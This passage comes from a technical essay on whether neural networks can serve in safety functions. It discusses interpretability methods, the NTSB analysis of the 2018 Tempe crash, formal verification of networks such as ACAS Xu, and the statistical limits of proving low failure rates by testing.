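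Another approach is to train a simpler substitute model, such as a short list of rules, to imitate the network. People can read the substitute in full, and engineers could apply the standard methods to it. However, a substitute can match the network on most inputs without reproducing its rare errors. Suppose the network misses one person in 10,000. A substitute with the single rule "the network detects every person" would agree with it for 99.99% of people and explain none of its misses. A substitute can help describe what the network normally does, but the engineers are investigating an unexpected output.

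### Features and circuits inside the network

In mechanistic interpretability, the most ambitious approach, researchers try to find out what the parts of a network compute. In the best case, the developers would find one part that responds to coats and another that responds to human outlines, and could trace how the first suppressed the second.

Single units rarely have such a clear role, because many respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activity in one layer as a sum of a few features from a long list. They try to name each feature from the inputs that activate it. Barez and colleagues say this worked on networks with billions of weights by mid-2024, but they also list problems, including that a new training run can produce different features.

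How much of a network's behaviour these features account for depends on the measure. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) identifies three measures that people treat as estimates of the same unexplained remainder, although they are not interchangeable. The first is the share of variation in a layer's activity that the features leave out. The second is the share of traced influence that passes through unexplained error terms. The third is how often researchers found their own explanation satisfying. The best-known figure of the third kind comes from Anthropic's researchers, who reported in 2025 that they had gained satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they had tried on a language model.

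Another common measure is loss recovered, which *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) uses. Researchers replace a layer's activity with its reconstruction from features and see how much worse the network gets:

loss recovered = (L₀ − L_features) / (L₀ − L_original)

L is the network's average error, and L₀ is that error when the layer's activity is set to zero. If the error is 2 normally, 10 with the layer at zero, and 2.4 when the features replace the layer's activity, the loss recovered is 95%. This figure is an average over ordinary inputs, so it can hide failures on rare ones. Suppose kneeling workers appear in one picture out of 10,000, and the features leave out whatever the network uses to detect them, which raises the error on those pictures by 5. The average error rises by only 0.0005, and the loss recovered falls by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. *Feature Superposition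 in Neural Networks* also points to tests on artificial data in which the method recovered rare features less well than common ones, which is a drawback for anyone studying unusual inputs.

Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right features either. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports 200 training runs on data with 256 known features. No run found all 256, and only 44 found even one. The matches made up 0.42% of those possible, although the reconstruction error was as low as 0.0000027 in the best setting. Features may be easier to recover in real networks, but the true features there are unknown, so nobody can check the results in the same way.

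A circuit is the part of a network that carries out a particular task. To test a proposed circuit, researchers replace the computation outside it and measure how well this preserves the network's output, which they call faithfulness. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that faithfulness depends heavily on the examples used to find the circuit. In one language model, a circuit found with arithmetic problems scored 0.92 on arithmetic but 0.04 on working out who receives something in a sentence. A circuit found with a mixture of both tasks scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.84 on the other task. The camera's developers therefore need examples of the unusual input before they can find the circuit that handles it.

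A faithfulness score can also mislead. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of circuits of equal size and found cases where the circuit with the higher score reproduced the intact network less well. This is probably because the score is measured with everything outside the circuit replaced, and a circuit can do well in that artificial situation without doing the same in normal operation. An explanation can also be consistent with itself and still mispredict what the network does, so *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces influences inside an image generator, switches off one feature at a time in the original network and compares the actual effect with the predicted one.

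Safety engineers would recognise this check because it tests a predicted cause by removing it. It could eventually make internal explanations useful for root cause analysis. Barez and colleagues consider it unclear whether these methods are good enough yet for serious failures that other methods miss, and they list false confidence from partial understanding as a risk.

### The Tempe crash

The automated test car that killed a woman pushing a bicycle in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 was a Volvo run by Uber. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, had access to the car's recorded data, so its investigation shows what experts can explain after such a failure. The car first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, and then changed its classification of her repeatedly:

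| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still, then moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between the same two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
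| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Investigators could explain the predicted paths completely. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software discarded its earlier positions and treated it as new. The software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow that lane, and that an unknown object would stay where it was. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as either standing still or travelling in the next lane, until she was almost in front of the car.

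They could also explain why the car didn't brake hard. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared. If avoiding a collision required harder braking, the software suppressed braking for one second to prevent false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. If a collision was still unavoidable after that second, it slowed the car only gently and sounded an alert. Based on the recorded speeds, the late prediction roughly doubled the braking needed to stop. With 1.2 seconds left, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact at 43 miles an hour, and stopping would have taken about 8.3 metres per second squared. With 2.5 seconds left, it was about 48 metres away and would have needed about half as much braking.

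These explanations led to repairs, which NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes. Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes, and to stop suppressing braking. Each change follows from a known cause and applies to every object the car meets, whether or not anyone has tested it.

The NTSB's explanations of the changing classifications don't let an engineer determine why the software classified the woman as a vehicle at 4.2 seconds and a bicycle at 2.6, or which other pedestrians it would misclassify in the same way. Its account of the recorded data attributes the failure to classify her as a pedestrian to her crossing away from a crosswalk, because the design did not consider jaywalkers. That doesn't fit the report's own description of the software, in which a missing crosswalk affects the path predicted for a pedestrian, not whether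 someone is classified as one. The software could even predict a path across the road for a person it continually classified as a pedestrian. In its later analysis, the NTSB lists the wrong classification and the lack of a jaywalking goal as separate problems, and says about the classification only that identifying objects is difficult for any such system.

Uber later ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. It reported that the new version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and began to brake more than 4 seconds before it. The listed changes concern path prediction, braking and Volvo's own safety systems, none of which would correct a classification. The new version also contained other changes, and the NTSB doesn't identify which of them corrected it. The rerun therefore shows that the new software handles this woman on this road, much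 as a retrained detector might handle the kneeling worker, but not that the cause of the misclassification is gone.

The crash is limited evidence about neural networks. The factual report describes the classifier as a combination of three sensor systems with rules about which to prefer, so part of the alternation may have come from those rules. Investigators could also explain some causes of the crash without analyzing software. The operator was watching a television show on her phone, and Uber had switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, which avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations in Volvo's simulations. Fixing the causes that investigators could explain would have been enough to prevent this death. That won't always be true. In the illustrative machine, for example, the score alone determines whether the arm stops.

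### Whether an explanation is necessary

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people should stop trying to explain opaque models in high-stakes decisions and use models that are interpretable by design. An explanation that agreed with the network in every case could replace it. Any simpler explanation must be wrong for some inputs, and the user doesn't know which. Rudin also disputes that interpretable models have to be less accurate, particularly where the inputs are meaningful quantities such as age or blood pressure.

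Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, took the other side in the same year, using medicine as his example. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they were right to, because it demonstrably helped. But plausible theories have led doctors to adopt treatments that turned out to be useless or harmful. London concludes that careful evidence of accuracy and reliability matters more than an explanation of how something works.

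His warning about plausible theories applies to saliency maps, which can look convincing but have little to do with the network. It also applies to interpretable models, since a rule like "stop for anything orange" is readable but dangerous. Engineers already accept unexplained hardware failures if they have a failure rate from many similar devices.

For rare, severe failures, however, Rudin's argument fits better. London's argument depends on someone having demonstrated reliability, which medicine can do for common effects. But a trial with 3,000 patients has only about a one-in-four chance of including anyone who suffers a side effect that affects one patient in 10,000, and the machine with the camera may miss only one person in ten million. When testing can't demonstrate such a low rate, engineers have to use the cases they have examined to infer what will happen in those they haven't,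 and for that they need to know what causes the failure. The engineer who found the zeros in the vessel's memory could list every pressure at which the trip would be late before any of them occurred.

Doctors can watch for side effects after a drug goes on sale and withdraw it if necessary, although some patients will suffer first. But when a network fails to detect a worker, the first failure may be fatal. If the owner can't explain the failure, the only safe assumption is that it could happen again at any machine that uses the same weights.

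London's argument is stronger for the fenced machine that needs only SIL 1, because the developers can use staged entries to test directly whether failures stay within the permitted rate.

Rudin's remedy is hard to apply to images because pixels are not meaningful quantities like blood pressure, and no one has written a readable set of rules that detects people in a picture as well as a network does. One compromise is to train a network so that its explanations are reliable from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires that the explanation correctly predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone changes the input, and that the network be trained on inputs changed in that way. Without that training, blanking out the coat to see its effect creates another unusual picture, and the network's score for it may be as unreliable as the one that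 needed explaining.

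## Whether mathematical proof can cover the possible inputs

If engineers could prove that the camera's network stops the arm for every person who comes near, they would have much less need to explain its scores. Proofs about neural networks take the form

for every input x in the set X, the output f(x) has the property P.

For the vessel, X could be every pressure from 30 to 100 bar, and P could be "the valve closes". Programs called verifiers search for a counterexample, an input in X for which P is false. A verifier may find one, prove P by showing that none exists, or give up. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) defines a verifier as sound if every property it reports as proved holds, and complete if it can prove every property that holds. Soundness matters more in a safety function because an unsound verifier can approve a dangerous network, while incompleteness only means that some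 true properties go unproved.

A correct proof can be of little use if engineers choose the wrong property. The boiler network had no training data above 150 °C, and at 200 °C it estimates 11 bar when the true pressure is 15.5. Let X be all temperatures from 100 to 200 °C. If P is "the estimate is within 0.5 bar of the steam tables", the verifier finds a counterexample and the developers learn of the fault before the network goes into service. If P is "a higher temperature never gives a lower estimate", the verifier proves it, because the network's output is a rising straight line outside its training data, but the valve would still stay open at 200 °C.

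### Dividing a network into straight pieces

ReLU networks are well suited to proof because each unit either passes its total on or outputs zero. Once we fix which of the two each unit does, the network is a linear formula.

With one input and one layer of 100 such units, the output consists of at most 101 straight pieces. Each piece has its lowest value at one of its ends, so a verifier can check that the output stays above a limit by calculating the output at both ends of each piece. With more inputs, the pieces become regions, and a standard method called linear programming can check each one quickly.

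The number of regions makes proof difficult, since 300 units with two states each have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many of these combinations can't occur, but a verifier has to identify them.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that the problem is NP-complete. This means that anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly, by running the network on it, but that finding one is as hard as the hardest problems in a large family for which nobody knows a method that is always fast. Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle has many true-or-false variables and a list of conditions such as "a or b or c is true". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can test a condition:

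1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + c))

The result is 1 if at least one of the three is true, and 0 otherwise. For a puzzle with 50 conditions, the network adds up 50 such results, so its output can reach 50 only if the puzzle has a solution. (Extra units keep the inputs very close to 0 or 1.) A verifier that could always quickly determine whether the output can reach 50 could therefore quickly solve every puzzle of this kind.

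This result concerns the worst case. A network trained to estimate a pressure need not resemble a hard puzzle, and verifiers often have to check only a tiny fraction of the combinations.

### Bounds and case splitting

Verifiers avoid most of their work by calculating bounds. They take a whole range of inputs and calculate a range that must contain every resulting output. If everything in that output range satisfies property P, they have proved P for all those inputs without examining any regions.

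The calculated range can be much too wide. Suppose two units receive the same input x, which lies between −1 and 1, and the network subtracts one from the other:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x)

The true output is always 0. Interval arithmetic, the simplest way of calculating bounds, gives each ReLU a range of 0 to 1. It doesn't track that both depend on the same x, so its range for y has to include the cases where one is 0 and the other is 1, and runs from −1 to 1.

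A better method expresses the bounds in terms of x. Over this range, ReLU(x) lies between the lines x/2 and (x + 1)/2. The difference is therefore at most (x + 1)/2 − x/2 = 0.5 and, by the same argument, at least −0.5.

To get the exact answer, the verifier splits the problem at x = 0. For negative x, both units output 0, so y = 0. For positive x, both output x, and a verifier that keeps the outputs as linear expressions calculates x − x = 0. Splitting alone isn't enough, because interval arithmetic on the positive half still gives a range of −1 to 1.

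| Method | Range calculated for y |
| --- | --- |
| Interval arithmetic | −1 to 1 |
| Straight-line bounds | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| Split at 0, then interval arithmetic | 0 for negative x, −1 to 1 for positive x |
| Split at 0, then linear expressions | 0 |

The straight-line bounds prove P at once if P is "y is less than 0.6", but if P is "y is less than 0.1", they leave it undecided and the verifier has to split. Modern verifiers calculate bounds, split only the cases that remain undecided, calculate tighter bounds for each half, and repeat. Every split can double the work, so the quality of the bounds largely determines how big a problem a verifier can handle.

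### The collision-avoidance networks

The best-known application is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that advises when unmanned aircraft should turn. Its designers calculated the best advice for a large grid of situations and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concern about the memory of certified aircraft computers. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table. The version Katz and colleagues studied has 45 networks and needs less than 3 megabytes.

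Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the action with the lowest score becomes the advice. Each combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation has its own network.

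Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for networks because a network could misbehave on an input between the tested ones. Their verifier, Reluplex, looks for a counterexample by assigning the units values that may at first break the ReLU rule, then repairing the units one by one. It splits a unit into its two cases only after repairing it five times. After splitting about 10% of the units, it could often settle all the others from their bounds.

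They checked ten properties:

| Property | Networks | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, out of time for 4 |
| In similar situations, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | Proved for all |
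| The advice is consistent within a particular region (six properties) | 1 each | 4 proved, 1 counterexample, 1 out of time |

The 41 proofs in the first row took about 110 hours in total. The 35 counterexamples in the second row turned out to be acceptable. The networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice, so they may keep advising a turn even when the other aircraft is far away. The property in that row was wrong, even though the inputs were five meaningful quantities and the developers had a complete table of right answers. One counterexample, in the last row, exposed a real disagreement with that table. Simulations had also shown the disagreement, and the developers planned to correct it by retraining.

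Verifiers have become much faster since then. In July 2026, an annual competition posed the ten properties as 186 separate questions, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. Three verifiers answered all of them, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

The ten properties rule out some kinds of bad advice. They do not show that the networks agree with the table everywhere.

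### Networks with a table of corrections

Another approach, called a Safety Net, is meant to agree completely with the original table. Developers run the trained network on every grid point of that table and, wherever the network is wrong, store the right answer in a smaller table. In service, the system checks the smaller table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry.

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, built two safety nets for simplified open-source versions of the aircraft systems, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents.

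| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Grid points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the correction tables | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

The combined systems give the right answer at every grid point, by construction. This would be true even with worse networks, but the correction tables would have to be larger. The developers trained and tested on the same data, which is normally a serious mistake but is legitimate here because the grid contains every input that the network will ever receive.

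Christensen and colleagues compare the sizes of their Safety Nets with the 4,096 MiB or more that a full ACAS X table would need. This overstates the saving, because their simplified systems have far fewer grid points. The output at each point is one of a few pieces of advice, so a plain list could store it in one byte. The list would take about 2.1 MiB for turns and 35 MiB for climbs and descents, in both cases less than the Safety Net. They estimate that storing the corrections more compactly would shrink the Safety Net for climbs and descents to about 20 MiB, which is smaller than the list. Compression would be more valuable in the real systems, which have up to 1.2 billion grid points in each part, but they warn against using their results to estimate the size of a production version.

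The measured situation rarely falls exactly on a grid point, so the Safety Net gives the advice for the nearest one. In the system for turns, 41 values of each angle cover the full circle, so neighbouring values are about 9 degrees apart. The guarantee applies only to the grid points and does not show that the nearest point's advice is right for the actual situation. The original tables instead interpolated between neighbouring points.

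Rounding the vessel's pressure to the nearest whole bar would turn a reading of 30.4 into 30, and the valve would stay open although the pressure had passed the limit. Engineers could avoid this by always rounding up, but for an angle between two aircraft, neither rounding direction is always safe.

An earlier Safety Net, from 2021, used proof to cover the gaps. Its developers divided the inputs into 304,000 boxes and used verifiers to check that the network's advice was consistent with the table throughout each box. Where they could not prove this, they stored the table's answer. That guarantee covers the points in between, but the study fixed the speeds of both aircraft and considered only one value of the remaining time.

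For safety functions with a few measured inputs, proof can cover the whole operating domain if engineers trust the table or formula they compare the network with. Such functions often need no network, because engineers can use the table or formula directly. The aircraft networks were attractive only because the table was too big.

### What verifiers could prove in 2026

The annual competition shows how far the methods extend beyond such small problems. Eleven teams entered thirteen verifiers in 2026. The main part had 24 groups of problems, up from 16 the year before, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It combines case splitting with straight-line bounds whose slopes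 it tunes for each problem.

The overall percentage depends heavily on which questions the teams proposed. Nearly a third of them concern very small networks, with about 4,000 parameters (weights and constants), that classify sentences. On the other hand, the people who proposed some of the image questions had removed the easiest ones. Individual groups are more informative:

| Task | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Answered by the best verifier |
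| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 100% of 186 |
| Remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 100% of 62 |
| Distance to a vehicle in generated pictures | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 95% of 21 |
| Sorting small photographs into 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 80% of 200 |

The difficulty of a proof depends on the network's size, the number of inputs that vary and the range over which they vary, so size alone does not rule out a proof. The competition included an image network with 138 million parameters, though in some of its 18 questions only a single pixel could change. When Katz and colleagues checked one aircraft situation in 2017, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that the advice stayed the same under changes of up to 0.01 in each input, and about four hours for changes of up to 0.1.

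Engineers can prove something useful about a network without writing down every right answer. Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, proposed the questions about aircraft parts for a network that predicts how long a part will last. They include whether a small measurement error changes the prediction too much, whether the prediction moves in the right direction when the measurements shift, and whether it stays within an expected range under given conditions. As the boiler example showed, a network can have such properties and still be dangerously wrong, but each proof could rule out one kind of error.

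### Disturbed pictures and new scenes

For the person detector, engineers would like X to be all pictures that show a person near the machine, but nobody can define that set in terms of pixel values. Verifiers usually take one stored picture that the network gets right instead, and try to prove that the network gives the same answer for every picture whose pixel values all differ only slightly from the stored one. This property is called robustness to small disturbances, including deliberate ones such as adversarial examples. The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) covers the use of formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks.

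Even this substitute is hard to prove for every picture. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained to be easy to prove robust. One of them sorted 83.5% of small test photographs into the correct one of ten categories. With up to 1,000 seconds for each photograph, α,β-CROWN could prove robustness to changes of up to 2 of the 255 brightness steps for 66.0% of them. When the allowed change was 8 steps, a similar network classified 57.2% correctly, and the share with a proof fell to 35.5%. A missing proof does not mean the network will fail in service, because the worst disturbance may never occur. But a developer who relied on proof alone would have no guarantee for a third or more of the photographs.

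A successful proof covers an enormous number of nearly identical pictures. If each of the 921,600 values in the camera's picture can move up or down by as much as two steps, there are five possibilities for each value and about 10^644,000 possible pictures. To a person, they all look like the original. The worker kneels in the same place and wears the same coat in all of them, so the proof does not cover pictures in which he raises an arm.

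Changes in the scene are harder to cover because they alter many pixels by large amounts. One group of questions in the competition concerns an indoor camera that moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by about a quarter of a thousandth of a degree. A technician wiping the lens could easily move it further. For another group, which tests an object detector, the proposers replaced most of the detector with a much smaller network and used pictures of 52 by 52 pixels, less than a hundredth of the area of the camera's picture. The property to be proved is that at least one of the detector's boxes still finds the same object after a small disturbance.

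A promising way to address the missing specification is to join the network to a generator, a second network that draws pictures from a few meaningful numbers. In the competition's vehicle example, the generator receives a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and draws a vehicle at that distance. The verifier then checks whether the first network's distance estimate matches the requested distance for every combination of the five inputs within small ranges. A generator for the person detector could take posture, clothing, position and lighting as inputs. The statement "for every posture and coat in these ranges, the score exceeds 0.5" is close to what the safety engineers want.

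However, the proof would cover only the pictures that the generator can produce. If the generator has never learned to produce a worker behind a large sheet of cardboard, the proof does not cover that case. The generator is also a trained network, and it may turn the numbers for "kneeling" into a picture in which nobody could recognise a person. Developers would have to compare its pictures with real ones, so they would again face the problem of finding the unusual cases. The method would still help, because they could check a list of postures and coats for omissions much more easily than a set of pixel values.

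Proofs can also be useful without covering every person. Suppose the developers have 10,000 stored pictures of people and worry about a failing lamp. For each picture, they could try to prove that the arm still stops at every brightness between 70% and 100% of the original. Only one number varies, so this is far easier than allowing all pixels to change independently. If they succeed, they have checked the effect of dimming on those 10,000 pictures more thoroughly than by testing a few brightness levels. But they still don't know how often the network will miss people unlike those in the pictures.

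### Rounding errors and mistakes in verifiers

Most verifiers treat a network as a formula with exact numbers, but computers round. Neural networks usually use 32-bit numbers, and each addition or multiplication can introduce a small error, so the result can depend on the order of the operations. *No Soundness in the Real World* gives an example in the more precise 64-bit format, with rounding downwards. Adding 1 to 2⁵³ and then subtracting 2⁵³ gives 0, while subtracting before adding gives the correct answer, 1.

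Suppose a verifier proves that the score for a person is always at least 0.5000001, and the machine stops at anything above 0.5. A different processor might add the same products in another order and get 0.4999999. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) searched systematically for inputs where such differences contradicted the robustness claims of a complete verifier, and found them. They also designed networks that made an incomplete verifier give wrong results. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), the differences are large enough to invalidate many of verifiers' proofs.

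One remedy is to leave a margin for rounding errors. If the verifier proves that the score is at least 0.51, rounding errors below 0.01 cannot bring it below 0.50. Someone still has to show that the errors stay below 0.01 for this network on this computer. Some verifiers take rounding into account when they calculate bounds. Others check the program that will run, usually written in C, instead of the mathematical formula. Checking the program fits safety practice, since engineers finalize the program and the processor before the function goes into service, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* finds only a few studies that do it.

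Verifiers are complicated programs and can contain bugs. In the 2026 competition, the organisers recorded 94 answers from the fourth-placed verifier as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, and one from the winner. The second-placed verifier had none, although its developers had created it in two months with an AI programming assistant. A false counterexample is easy to expose by running the network, but a false proof is harder to detect because no single run can confirm a statement about infinitely many inputs. For this reason, the organisers include some questions with known answers. They also hope eventually to require each verifier to produce a proof that another program can check. An assessor would then have to trust only the checker, which can be much shorter than the verifier.

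### A correct network in an unsafe loop

A network that has the stated property for every input can still be part of a system that fails. Suppose a network controls the pressure in the vessel, and a verifier has proved that it always pushes the pressure back towards the target. If each correction is 2.5 times the error, a pressure that starts 1 bar too high becomes 1.5 bar too low, then 2.25 bar too high, then about 3.4 bar too low. Every correction is in the right direction, as proved, but the swings grow until the safety-instrumented function has to act.

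The proofs about ACAS Xu had the same gap. They concerned the advice in a single situation, and Katz and colleagues left open whether an aircraft that kept following the advice would avoid a collision. Other researchers later proved this kind of property for the simplified versions by calculating all the positions the two aircraft could reach.

Verifiers can handle such loops if someone supplies a model of the equipment. One group of questions in the 2026 competition covers control tasks with two to six state variables, such as position and speed. In each task, a network marks certain states as safe. The verifier has to prove that every marked state meets the safety limits and that the controller never moves the system from a marked state to an unmarked one, or find a counterexample. Three verifiers answered all 12 questions, producing six proofs and six counterexamples. Because the proofs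 cover every state within the given limits, they are much closer to what a safety function needs than a proof about disturbances to one picture.

However, these proofs rely on the model of the equipment. In another group of questions, about a small flying drone, the model is itself a neural network that approximates the drone's motion, so the proof holds for the real drone only to the extent that the approximation is accurate. Conventional safety functions have a similar weakness, because a proof about the vessel's comparison would not cover a stuck transmitter or a slow valve. Engineers could also take the usual precautions against those failures when using a network with a few measured inputs.

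## Whether testing can show the required failure rate

Engineers can't prove that the network will detect every person who might walk up to the machine, but they can send many people past the camera and count how many it misses. They don't have to define a person in pixel values or explain any score. The difficulty is that they need more tests as the permitted failure rate shrinks.

### The number of tests without a failure

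Suppose that a network fails on each demand with probability p and that the tests are independent. It gets through one test with probability 1 − p, and through n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers want this second probability to be small, so that a network as bad as p would very probably have failed at least once. For a confidence of C they need

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C, so n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p).

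At 99% confidence, showing that p is no higher than 0.001 takes about 4,600 tests, and showing that it meets the vessel's 0.0005 takes about 9,200. The logic solver's share of the vessel's budget, 0.000075, takes about 61,400. When p is small, the number of tests n is close to 4.6 / p at 99% confidence and 3 / p at 95%. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) tabulates these multiples for each SIL.

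If a function runs continuously and fails at a rate of λ per hour, the chance of no failure in t hours is e^(−λt). Showing with 99% confidence that the rate is no higher than λ therefore takes t = 4.6 / λ hours of testing without a failure. For the upper limit of SIL 3, one dangerous failure in ten million hours, that is 46 million hours, or about 5,250 years. The table uses the upper limit of each SIL and 99% confidence.

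| Level | Rare demands: tests with no failure | Rare demands: tests with one failure | Continuous: years with no failure | Continuous: years with one failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SIL 1 | 44 | 64 | 53 | 76 |
| SIL 2 | 459 | 662 | 525 | 757 |
| SIL 3 | 4,600 | 6,640 | 5,250 | 7,570 |
| SIL 4 | 46,000 | 66,400 | 52,500 | 75,700 |

A test planned from the start to allow one failure must be about 44% longer than a test that allows none. If the engineers instead plan for no failures and extend the test only after seeing one, the chance of passing a network whose failure rate is exactly at the limit rises from 1% to about 1.6%.

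A test that allows no failures also often rejects networks that meet the requirement. A network has only a 10% chance of passing if its failure rate is half the permitted rate, and a 63% chance if it is a tenth of the permitted rate. Developers who want to be fairly sure of passing therefore need either a network that fails far less often than permitted or a longer test that allows some failures.

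*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces IEC 61508's own, stricter table, which comes from an informative annex on software that already has a history of use. Most of its figures are ten times higher because they use the strict end of each band, so SIL 3 requires 46,000 demands. One entry looks like a misprint, since it gives fewer hours at SIL 1 for 99% confidence than for 95%.

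### The limits described in 1993

Two papers from 1993 still shape this debate. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing. They calculated the chance that it runs for another t hours as

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

The program therefore has an even chance of running without failure for as long as it already has. An observer must see a billion hours of failure-free operation to have even odds of a billion more. Someone who wants even odds of a million hours, but will test for only a thousand, must be almost certain before the test begins that the program can achieve the million.

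Finding and fixing faults doesn't remove the problem. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system whose estimated mean time to failure rose from 289 to 1,054 during testing. This less than fourfold improvement took almost twelve times as much testing. Faults that often cause errors show up early, and those that remain rarely cause them. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

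Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. At that rate, testing a single copy would take 1.14 million years on average to produce one failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. They also extrapolated from an experiment in which a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after one bug was removed to 0.0008 after six were. On that trend, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

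These targets are at or beyond the strict end of SIL 4, so the most extreme figures don't apply to an ordinary SIF. Butler and Finelli also describe an exception: if a system receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing are enough even for their target. They set this case aside because slow systems usually take longer to test and somebody has to check the answers. But the vessel comes close to this case, because a network that replaced the pressure comparison could go through 61,400 simulated demands in 17 hours at one second each, and a one-line program could check every answer.

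### The debate since then

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their argument almost twenty years after making it. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the number of tests was less of an obstacle. Doubts about the test equipment and about how correct answers were determined had become more important. They also rejected the fixed limits, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, that other writers had read into their original paper. In their view, the limit depends on the system, the evidence engineers can collect about it, and what those engineers know about similar systems.

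Daniels and Tudor object to the whole approach because the formula assumes the same chance of failure on every run. A program can have a counter that works 65,535 times and is certain to fail the next time. A program that mishandles 29 February can run for 35,040 hours from 1 March 2016 without failing, then fail on 29 February 2020.

The example of the counter hardly applies to a network that judges each picture separately with fixed weights, because such a network keeps no memory of earlier pictures. The calendar example is more worrying, because tests of the person detector from March to October would miss the low winter sun shining into the camera. The formula treats the chance of failure as constant, which is true only while the mix of people and conditions stays the same.

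### Whether the tests resemble real demands

Ladkin and Littlewood require the inputs in future use to have exactly the same distribution as those in the test. Their example of why is software with a hidden maintenance mode, in which it stops performing its safety function. Suppose a particular combination of inputs switches this mode on. If that combination is absent from the operating records but occurs now and then in a new plant, the software can fail regularly there despite years of recorded operation without failure.

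The same thing can happen to the camera even without a hidden mode. Suppose one person in 1,000 is kneeling, and the network misses half of all kneeling people and nobody else, so it misses one person in 2,000 overall. If the developers stage 46,000 approaches with colleagues who all walk upright, they will see no misses and conclude with 99% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, when the true rate is five times as high. Staging more approaches with upright colleagues would make the developers more confident in this wrong conclusion.

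Goldman and Tsotsos argue that this is normal for image test sets. The people who build these sets usually choose categories, set a number of pictures for each, and fill the quotas with whatever they can find. Survey researchers call this quota sampling, and studies found that its results differed from those of good random samples. Balancing a collection for skin colour or weather doesn't correct for factors that nobody thought to balance.

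Goldman and Tsotsos also ask whether a billion pictures could represent 10²⁰ possible ones. A truly random sample of that size could, because its accuracy depends on the number of pictures in it and hardly at all on the number left out. But the pictures people choose are often not a random sample. Goldman and Tsotsos accept that random sampling is sometimes possible, for example by collecting every X-ray taken in one hospital over a year. Such a sample supports conclusions about that hospital if its X-rays change little from year to year.

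An owner could do something similar by running the network on every approach to the machine while light beams control the arm. At ten approaches an hour, showing fewer than one miss in ten million would take 525 years on one machine, or about six months on 1,000 machines. But those machines would be in 1,000 different workplaces, and a good average could hide a much higher miss rate in one dark workshop. The owners would also have to notice every miss, because Ladkin and Littlewood say the method requires perfect detection of failures. Light beams would show that something had crossed the entrance, but someone would still have to determine whether it was a person or a pallet.

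### Video frames and other dependent tests

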